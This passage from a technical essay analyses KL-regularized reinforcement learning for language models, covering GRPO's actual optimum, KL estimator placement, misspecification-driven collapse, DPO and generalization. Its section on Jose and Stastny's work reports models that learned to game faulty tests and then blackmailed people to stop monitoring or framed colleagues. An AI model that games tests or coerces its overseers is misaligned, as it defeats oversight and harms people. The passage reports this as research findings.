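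*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the KL-penalized objective. The training time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training slow if it gives them nearly equal scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward model sometimes produced better results than training on the true reward because the model's scores varied more.

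GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers fail or all succeed, every difference is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Some methods compare rewards with a fixed value instead, so a group of failures still produces an update. That update makes the sampled failures less likely, but it can't indicate which unsampled answer is right.

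A group of G independent answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate:

| Success rate | At least one success in 8 answers | At least one success in 64 answers | Average number of 8-answer groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 125 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 125,000 |
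| One in a billion | 0.0000008% | 0.000006% | 125 million |

Groups without any contrast are common in practice. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups would carry no signal with eight answers per group, and 17% with 64. They assume that the 11.2% of problems the model always or never solved in 64 attempts would give no signal at any group size. This is too pessimistic, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

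The proportion can be much higher during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at multiple checkpoints. Checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is only weak evidence that all-fail problems hurt performance, because a weaker model also fails more problems.

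Even the prompt's wording can determine whether training starts. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 0.08% of the questions, so only about 40 of 6,400 groups would have contained a success. With three examples, it solved 18%, about 80% of groups contained both successes and failures, and training more than doubled its accuracy. For a question with a 0.08% success rate, the target would be right more than half the time at any β below 0.14, so the formula predicts a large gain even with the prompt that provides almost no training signal.

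Selecting training data can remove hard problems. *GIST* keeps a problem only if at least four of 16 ordinary samples are correct, so a problem with a 10% success rate is kept about 7% of the time.

### Answers beyond the base model's reach

Researchers often measure the range of problems a model can solve by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k unchanged or sometimes lower. The paper explains that a problem with no correct samples offers no successful reasoning to reinforce, and concludes that training needs some outside structure to make progress on such problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can also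 eliminate solutions the base model could find with repeated attempts.

Hou's results fit this account. The untrained model solved 77% of a sample of 512 questions at least once in 32 attempts. Over 200 training steps, single-attempt accuracy on held-out questions rose from 21–23% to 47–50%. Training could have produced this gain just by giving more probability to solutions the untrained model already produced occasionally.

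In other experiments, models have learned to solve problems they previously failed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a nontrivial fraction of the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. In standard training, losses on other problems increasingly offset such gains. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing.

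These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If its success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, it will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time. With another 256 attempts per problem, the same untrained model would solve 23% of such problems at least once. Any count of newly solved problems therefore has to allow for sampling noise, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* does in a separate analysis.

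Reweighting can also make such a problem easy. At β = 0.1, the target raises a success rate of 0.1% to 96%. The exact target raises the success rate on every problem that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it can only raise pass@k. A rise in pass@256 or pass@1024 is therefore consistent with the formula, while a fall departs from it.

The same reasoning explains how training can progress on problems where all eight samples fail. With a 1% success rate, all eight fail 92% of the time, but over ten passes with eight new samples each, the chance of at least one success is 55%. The experiments show that training can go well beyond what a few hundred attempts reveal, but not that it can find a one-in-a-billion answer by chance. If a model learned to solve such a problem, the more likely explanation would be that it had learned something useful from other problems, an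 effect that the formula for a single prompt doesn't describe.

### What samples can recover, and the role of early luck

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) builds a training loss from the fact that all answers have the same modified reward at the optimum. The loss for a group is zero when all its answers have equal modified rewards. In the one-in-a-billion example, the untrained policy is far from the target, yet its loss is zero on all but about eight in a billion groups of eight answers. Zhang and Zhang train only on groups with mixed rewards, which excludes these zero-loss groups but also removes the prompt from training.

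A training run that samples certain answers often enough to equalize their modified rewards can recover the target's odds among those answers, but it can't learn how much probability the target gives to answers it has never sampled. An auditor who predicts the trained model by reweighting samples from the reference policy has the same limitation. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, the auditor will predict no change. That prediction will probably be right for the training run but wrong for the exact target.

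Chance matters most for answers that might appear once or twice in a run, rather than often or never, because each success changes what the model samples next. Suppose two correct answers are equally rare, so the target gives them equal probability, and each time one of them appears, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by five. The first success is equally likely to be either answer. The second is the same answer with probability 5/6, and if it is, the third is the same again with probability 25/26. The first three successes are therefore all the same answer 80% of the time, compared with 25% if training had no effect on later samples.

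GRPO strengthens the effect of a lucky success because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single correct answer among eight gets a weight of 2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets a weight of 1.

Hou observed that two runs can diverge widely by chance. With a bare question as the prompt, the model's initial success rate was 0.23%, so a step with 256 samples contained 0.6 correct answers on average. After 80 steps, a run with one random seed had reached 8.9% accuracy and was still improving, while a run with another was at 1.3%. In the better run, the share of answers in the required format rose from 23% to 69%, which gave later samples a better chance of passing the check. With the three-example prompt, two seeds finished a longer run at 47% and 50%. Two seeds per prompt are too few to measure the variation precisely, but the contrast between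 prompts is what we would expect from coverage, because no single success has much influence on later data when successes are common from the start.

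## What changes when the policy is a neural network?

In the exact-gradient analysis, each answer had its own adjustable number, so the policy could take any distribution. A neural network computes every probability from one shared set of weights, so changing one answer's probability usually changes others. Dymetman separates two ways this can keep training from reaching the target. Under misspecification, no setting of the weights produces the target, so even a perfect optimizer could not reach it. The optimization gap is the difference between the best available setting and the one gradient steps find. Shared weights also determine how the policy answers prompts outside the training set, where the formula gives no target.

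### Why conditioning is hard one token at a time

Scoring a complete answer under the target, up to the factor Z, takes only one pass through the reference policy and one reward check. Sampling an answer is harder because each next-token probability depends on Z(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of the prefix s.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example, the probability that a text will end in the word "love". For a ten-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, calculating this directly would mean summing over about 2 × 10⁴² possible texts. A network has to produce the equivalent of such a sum at every token.

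*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some easily scored distributions, no network of reasonable size can do this. The proof uses logical formulas. Suppose the prompt is the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", and a correct answer lists true-or-false values that satisfy it. If the reference policy picks each value by a coin flip, all 16 combinations are equally likely. Eleven satisfy the formula, and A is true in eight of those. The filtered model (the reference policy conditioned on being correct) therefore starts its answer with "true" with probability 8/11, about 0.73.

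Counting is easy with four variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, and there is probably no general shortcut. Any formula F can be extended with a new first variable to make a larger formula that is satisfied either when every variable is false, or when the new variable is true and F is satisfied. The filtered model gives "true" a positive probability as the first value only if F has a solution. A network that always got this probability right could therefore be used to determine whether any formula has a solution. This problem is NP-complete, and no one knows a fast general method for such problems.

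Lin and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that a polynomial amount of precomputed help would not make NP-complete problems easy. Trained weights are precomputed help, so the result holds however much data and computation go into training. Approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is also too hard in the worst case. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that conditioning can also be hard for much simpler conditions, such as how a text of fixed length must end. Exact conditioning is feasible for first-order Markov models, in which each token depends only on the one before it.

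These theorems concern the worst case, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked sets of texts cause the same difficulty. The difficulty also depends on β. At β ≈ 0.23, a correct answer has weight 81 and a wrong one has weight 1, so about 2,000 sampled completions would typically estimate Z(s) to within 10%. The hard cases arise when β is so small that one rare solution among an enormous number of completions can dominate the average.

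Lin and colleagues show that models can represent many more distributions if they write hidden text before the visible text. For example, it is easy to choose some values and then write a formula that they satisfy, but hard to start with the formula and find the values. But if the prompt already fixes the formula, a reasoning text of manageable length cannot make finding the values easy in every case.

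### A policy that cannot copy its first token

Dymetman studied misspecification in an example small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and every answer is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible answers. The nine answers whose first and last tokens match are correct. In the base model, each token depends on all the earlier ones, with random, mildly uneven probabilities, and about 35% of the answers it samples are correct. In the trained policy, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot copy the first token to the end.

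For each value of β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J, computing the gradient over all 27 answers, so there was no sampling noise.

| β | Entropy in nats | Most probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0,0,0 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0,0,0 (63%); 1,1,1 (20%); 2,2,2 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0,0,0 (97%); 0,1,0 and 0,2,0 (about 2% together) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0,0,0 (99.3%) |
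| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0,0,0 (99.6%) |

As β shrinks, the success rate rises to about 1. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, falls from about 3.1, when the policy is near the base model, to 0.04. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0, so the policy has lost most of the variety that the filtered model keeps.

Dymetman also measured the policy's total variation distance from the filtered model. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of answers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The distance falls at first, as the policy stops giving wrong answers, then rises as correct answers disappear. It settles near 0.67, although another policy in the same restricted class is only about 0.37 from the filtered model. Across eight random base models, the distance at β = 0.02 averaged 0.70, compared with about 0.36 for the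 closest policies Dymetman found.

### Why reverse KL prefers the narrow policy

The policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so to always be correct, the policy must use each middle token after only one first token. Such a policy can produce at most three of the nine correct answers, such as (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). To cover all nine, the policy has to choose the last token at random, and it will often be wrong. The policy with the smallest forward KL divergence from the filtered model covers all nine but is correct only 39% of the time.

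Reverse KL penalizes wrong answers heavily and missing answers lightly. A policy that always answers 0,0,0 diverges from the base model by about 2.2 nats, so at β = 0.01 it scores J ≈ 0.98. The policy that covers all nine answers scores at most 0.39, so the single-answer policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.28. In the reverse KL divergence from the target, an advantage in success rate is multiplied by 1/β while the divergence from the base model is not, so as β shrinks, the success rate comes to outweigh that divergence.

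A developer might agree with that ranking. The filtered model is never wrong, so even the policy at a distance of 0.37 from it could be wrong up to 37% of the time. In a restricted class, a more varied policy can make more mistakes.

Misspecification explains only part of the collapse. The class also contains policies arbitrarily close to a mixture of the answers 0,0,0; 1,1,1; and 2,2,2 in the filtered model's proportions. This mixture is always correct, and its three answers hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, so its distance from the filtered model is about 0.49. Its divergence from the base model is about 1.7 nats, which gives J ≈ 0.983 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.978 for the single answer. Gradient ascent therefore stopped at a policy worse than others in its class. These figures suggest that misspecification accounts for losing six of the nine correct answers and the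 optimizer for losing two more, whereas Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification.

The table suggests how this happened. At β = 0.1, the next most common answers also begin and end with 0. Once the policy nearly always ends with 0, an answer that begins with 1 nearly always fails, so training makes 1 rarer as a first token. Recovering 1,1,1 would require changing the first and last tokens together.

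### Collapse when the class contains the target

Dymetman then removed the restriction, letting the last token depend on both earlier ones. The policy class then contained the target for every positive β. Exact gradient descent from the base model still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gradient toward correct answers drove the policy close to a single answer before it could approach the target. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

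The two cases had the same objective and class and differed only in their starting point. This is direct evidence of path dependence without sampling noise, although Dymetman gives no figures for it.

The dependence need not be permanent in the unrestricted class. There, the gradient for the last token is zero only when its probabilities match the target's after every prefix. Once they do, the same argument applies to the middle token and then to the first. The target is therefore the only stationary point, as it was with one number per answer, so a long enough run would leave the collapsed policy. That could take much longer than the restricted experiment, whose 8,000 steps of size 0.1 add up to 800 units of training time. By the earlier estimate for two correct answers, at β = 0.01 the penalty would need roughly 50,000 units to start restoring an answer whose probability had fallen to 0.1%.

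Starting with a moderate β avoids much of this wait, because the policy already gives reasonable probability to many correct answers by the time β falls. A developer could apply the same idea by lowering β gradually during training.

### From 27 answers to a large network

The experiment shows that both gaps can cause collapse, but it doesn't measure how large either gap is in a language model. Dymetman chose a check that depends on exactly the information the restricted policy lacks. A transformer can use the first token when it chooses the last, so its limits would have to come from harder forecasts. Dymetman describes collapse at small β as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. The prediction rests partly on the observation that a network can memorize one correct answer much more easily than it can spread probability correctly over all of them.

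One way to look for the gaps in a real network is to change the measure of distance while keeping the target fixed. If training reached the target, the filtered model, the choice of measure would make no difference, because every such measure is zero at the target. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. They trained it on about 10,000 problems, using a family of divergences that runs from forward KL to reverse KL.

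The model trained with a setting near forward KL solved the largest share of test problems within 256 attempts, and also had better single-attempt accuracy than the starting model. Models trained with settings near reverse KL had still higher single-attempt accuracy, similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. On one problem, a model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

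Since the target was the same throughout, at least some of these models must have missed it. The experiment doesn't show why. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that different divergences can have different optima in a restricted class and can also lead training along different paths. They suggest starting near forward KL and moving gradually toward reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL from the start, that would show that the path matters. Finite samples could also contribute. The evidence comes from one model and one task.

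### Prompts outside the training set

With many prompts, the shortfall of a policy is an average over the training set:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·Σ d(x)·KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x))

Here d(x) is the share of training devoted to prompt x. If the network cannot match every target at once, these shares determine which targets it should match most closely. The share is zero for prompts outside the training set.

In practice, training changes behaviour on such prompts too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and found substantial gains on questions about science and common sense. Removing a set of internal features associated with these gains lowered the trained models' scores on all five question-answering tests, and amplifying the features improved the base model. Training on mathematics appears to have strengthened features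 that other tasks also use.

The same process can spread an unwanted habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward meant for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality also favoured mentions of goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblin mentions were thus nearly 80 times as common per response under that personality as in other responses, but the habit also spread to other modes. Shared weights are only part of the explanation, because examples containing the creatures also entered the supervised training data of a later model.

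### One set of weights, several characters

The earlier example of a helpful AI and a pretender left open whether a network would treat one character as the source of all its answers. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that does. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers correctly when the prompt carries label A and refuses when it carries label B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels.

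They then applied reinforcement learning only to prompts with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although no training prompt carried that label. Training under label B had the opposite effect. In preliminary runs that sampled answers instead of taking the most probable token, accuracy under the trained label doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as one would expect if training doubled Alice's share of the answers and left her ability unchanged.

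The pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held with 20 characters, each answering under three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one character that answered under all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 raised accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

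These models are artificial, with explicit labels, simple tasks, and characters created on purpose by the initial fine-tuning. Barzdukas and colleagues present them as proof that such failures are possible, not as a description of how ordinary models generalize.

The target on the training prompts doesn't determine behaviour on other prompts. Suppose a third character, Carol, answers correctly under both labels, and no character states a name. Alice and Carol give identical answers under label A, so any division of probability between them is equally close to the target. But the division affects how often the policy refuses under label B, where Alice always refuses and Carol always answers correctly.

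Which of them training reaches depends on the path it takes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when training adjusts only the characters' weights, the ordinary gradient increases the odds of the more common of two equally rewarded characters. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.3, Carol with 0.1 and Bob with 0.6, and each is always right when not refusing. The starting values and equations are the same as in the earlier example with two correct answers. When errors under label A have fallen to 1%, Carol's weight is 0.04 under the ordinary gradient and 0.25 under the natural gradient. The two models behave identically on every training prompt, but their accuracy under label B is 5% and 26%, respectively.

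### Effects of earlier training

Larger models can also have similar success in training but behave differently elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could earn the reward only by exploiting the tests, for example by exiting the program before they ran. In every group they compared, the models that learned to exploit the tests did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training.

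Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in unrelated situations, such as blackmailing people to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Models trained without special framing had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. When the training prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable, scores were about as low as for models that never learned to exploit them. A third group was first trained on synthetic documents that presented such exploits as compatible with good behaviour. These models described the exploits more favourably, yet their misconduct scores were higher, between 0.37 and 0.55.

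The groups had different prompts or starting models, so their exact targets differed. A success rate near 100% doesn't show that any model had reached its target. But the comparison does show that we can't predict behaviour elsewhere from success on the training task alone.

A further experiment suggests that the effects of reinforcement learning depend on associations the model learned earlier. Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents linking exploiting tests with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After reinforcement learning on the same programming task, this model gave consequentialist reasons for ethical choices much more often. Without the documents, learning to exploit tests had no such effect.

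In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the influence of training history more systematically, using small networks that navigate mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with different goals. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the final preferences.

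Maze tasks are very different from language tasks, and these agents learned new goals instead of reweighting a pretrained model's answers. Still, Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices with good accuracy by simulating how a few hidden variables would change during each stage of training. This worked even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit the simulation, but it required knowing the sequence of goals, not just the last one.

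## Do the algorithms in use aim at this target, and does it stay fixed?

The analysis so far assumes that training follows the gradient of J. Much of the software for training language models follows a different gradient, even on average. PPO with the KL penalty in the reward, the classic RLHF method, does follow the gradient of J, and direct preference optimization fits the same target by a different method. GRPO as usually implemented moves the model toward a different policy, and many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, so they have no unique optimum. The target also changes whenever developers reset the reference policy during training.

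### Three estimates of one divergence

The sum that defines KL(π‖π₀) runs over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from samples. Three estimates are common, usually called k1, k2 and k3 after a blog post by John Schulman. For a sampled answer y, let ℓ = log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Then

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + π₀(y)/π(y) − 1

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition. It is right on average but noisy, and it is negative for any answer that has become rarer. k3 adds terms to k1 that average to zero, usually reduce the noise, and keep the estimate from falling below zero. The average of k2 is wrong, but only slightly when the two policies are close.

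Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad estimate of its gradient. The average Σ π(y)·k(y) depends on the weights through both the sampling probabilities π(y) and the estimate k(y). If the software subtracts β·k(y) from the reward, the policy gradient accounts for the change in π(y) but treats k(y) as a fixed number. If it instead adds β·k(y) to the loss and differentiates it, the result accounts only for the change in k(y).

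With k1, the second part is zero on average, because the derivative of ℓ is ∇log π(y) and probabilities sum to one. Placing k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while placing it in the loss gives only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀‖π). Although k2 is a biased estimate, placing it in the loss gives the exact gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results.

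The earlier two-answer example shows the differences. The reference policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.51, and its derivative with respect to B's logit is 0.55.

| Estimate | Average value | Derivative if placed in the reward | Derivative if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
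| k3 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Placing k3 in the reward gives the right gradient minus the forward KL gradient, here 0.55 − 0.40. This difference can have the wrong sign. If B's probability falls to 0.01, a tenth of its reference value, k3 for B is 6.7, and training with this heavy penalty pushes B's probability further below the reference.

Tang and Munos call k3's restraining effect in the loss incidental because it comes entirely from the terms added to reduce noise. Multiplying those terms by any constant leaves the estimate correct on average but multiplies the restraint by the same constant.

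### What GRPO converges to

GRPO usually places k3 in the loss. If the rewards are left as they are, training then maximizes E[r] − β·KL(π₀‖π). In the textbook problem, all answers have the same value of r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) at the optimum. With k3 in the loss, they have the same value of r(y) + β·π₀(y)/π(y). Solving for π(y) gives the optimum that Tang and Munos report:

π(y) = β·π₀(y)/(λ − r(y))

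The constant λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. A reciprocal replaces the exponential. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, λ is about 2.11 at β = 1.

| Policy | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target, k1 in the reward | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Optimum, k3 in the loss | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The excellent answer is twice as common as it is under the target, and the good answer becomes rarer when it should become more common. In simulations with a table of answers, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 in the loss converged to the reciprocal form. Drawing more samples per step with the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the target.

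GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analysed both changes together. They looked for stationary policies, at which the average update is zero when the policy supplies its own samples. For large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y)/(1 − x(y)), where x(y) = (r(y) − average reward)/(β·σ)

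The average reward and its standard deviation σ depend on π, so π appears on both sides of the equation. Dividing by σ has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient from β to β·σ. This coefficient shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, even though the penalty is then more necessary.

With two answers, one correct and one wrong, the equation has an exact solution. Let p be the reference policy's success rate and s the stationary policy's. In a group of two different answers, normalization always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. The stationary condition is then β·(s − p) = s·(1 − s), which gives

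s = ½·[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)]

For large groups, the right side of the condition is √(s·(1 − s)) instead.

| Reference success rate | β | Textbook target | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| One in a billion | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

As β approaches zero, the textbook error rate shrinks exponentially, while GRPO's shrinks only in proportion to β or β². In the first row, the textbook target gives one wrong answer in eight billion, and GRPO with groups of two gives one in 28. In the last row, GRPO has the lower error rate. Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO's stationary success rate is at least 1 − β for groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) for large groups, however rare the correct answer was at first, although a real run would still have to sample that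 answer.

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's stationary policies resemble the textbook targets. On each prompt, the reference probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so correct answers keep their odds relative to each other, and the policy approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. On any single prompt, the policy is the textbook target for a coefficient other than β. For groups of two at β = 0.04, that coefficient is about 0.18 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.26 if it succeeds half the time. With more than two reward levels, there may be no such coefficient.

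Two changes together restore the textbook target, except that the reward is scaled by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. For groups of eight, this is like raising β by a seventh. The first change is to multiply each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's before differentiating, which makes the penalty a true reverse KL. The second is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. With only the first change, the objective can have more than one maximizer, and Vojnovic and Yun describe a case with two.

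Their analysis treats each answer as a single unit, but most software computes the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos point out that a token-level loss leaves out an early token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. With k3, the resulting gradient isn't that of any standard divergence between whole answers. A real GRPO run could therefore end at a policy different from both the textbook target and the reciprocal form.

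### Does the wrong gradient matter in practice?

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty, added noise | Unstable at several values of β |
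| k3 in the reward | Wrong, sometimes in sign | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Training with k3 in the reward may have collapsed because this penalty can make rare answers even rarer, although Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to bias and variance. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure with k1 in the loss for language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The estimated divergence fell far below zero, although the true divergence can't be negative, and the gradients grew uncontrollably.

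Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. Using either estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and this too performed better than k3 in the loss alone.

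Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. However, their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gradient, because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two objectives. In the two-answer case with p = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the optimum with k3 in the loss still errs 4.5% of the time, while the textbook target errs about once in 50 million answers. Smaller values of β generally did better in their experiments, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best. Some of k1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker restraint. A fairer test would tune β separately for each configuration.

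The penalty had a clearer benefit when the samples were out of date. Large training systems often generate answers with a copy of the model that is several updates old, and none of the four configurations then gives the correct gradient. With delays of 5 to 20 updates, training a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game was unstable without a penalty but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, at β = 0.005.

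### Fitting the target to preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the current policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as an approximate optimizer of the penalized objective and DPO as a method that uses the closed-form optimum to eliminate the explicit reward. In the usual model of labelers, the probability of preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards. At the optimum, this difference equals β times the change in their log-odds from the reference policy, so the model's prediction becomes

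P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where d = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))

The normalizer Z has cancelled, so the prediction uses only probabilities that a network can compute. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the three-answer example, labelers would prefer the excellent answer to the good one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the best fit raises the log-odds of the excellent answer over the good one by exactly 1, as the target does.

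DPO reaches the target only if the labelers' choices follow the assumed model and the comparisons link all the answers. If labelers compare only the good and excellent answers, the data fix the ratio between them at 0.54 excellent answers for each good one, but leave the poor answer's probability undetermined. A policy that gives the poor answer 99% of the time can fit the data as well as the target does. Lambert describes one remedy, an added loss term that keeps the preferred answer probable in absolute terms, not only relative to the rejected one.

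Each pair also needs enough comparisons. If labelers compare the excellent and good answers three times, the excellent one wins all three 39% of the time. When it does, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds of the excellent answer over the good one grow, for any positive β, so the result depends on when training stops or on what the network has learned from other pairs. DPO avoids the luck of on-policy sampling but depends on which comparisons the dataset happens to contain. It also needs a network that can represent the target and an optimizer that finds it.

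### Small penalties and none

When Vojnovic and Yun wrote, the default KL coefficient for GRPO in TRL, a widely used training library, was 0.04. Zhang and Zhang report that on-policy experiments with AGRO, which has the textbook target and trains by reducing the variance of modified rewards among answers to the same prompt, used 0.001. In the textbook formula, a coefficient of 0.04 multiplies the odds of success by 72 billion, and 0.001 multiplies them by about 10⁴³⁴. On any problem that the reference policy solves often enough for sampling to succeed, both targets are practically the filtered model. Choosing between these values barely changes the target, but it greatly changes how long the penalty takes to counteract drift.

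Other recipes drop the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, an open-source training system, does so to let the model explore and to save memory. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

At β = 0, every policy that always earns the top reward is optimal, and π₀ affects the result only as the starting point. As in the exact-gradient case, whether correct answers keep their reference log-odds then depends on the optimizer. The objective gives no reason to expect an unpenalized run to preserve these log-odds, but we can measure how closely it does so in trained models.

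Without a penalty, GRPO's normalization still matters when shared weights force trade-offs between prompts. For large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, it divides the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. A gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much at a 1% success rate as at 50%. The two objectives have the same optimum if the network can solve every prompt, but may have different optima if it must do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

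### Resetting the reference

Developers can also move the target deliberately. Lambert notes that the reference policy can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some methods replace it on a schedule with a copy of the current policy. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset, then

π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(r/β), π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π₀·exp(2r/β), and so on up to π_T ∝ π₀·exp(T·r/β)

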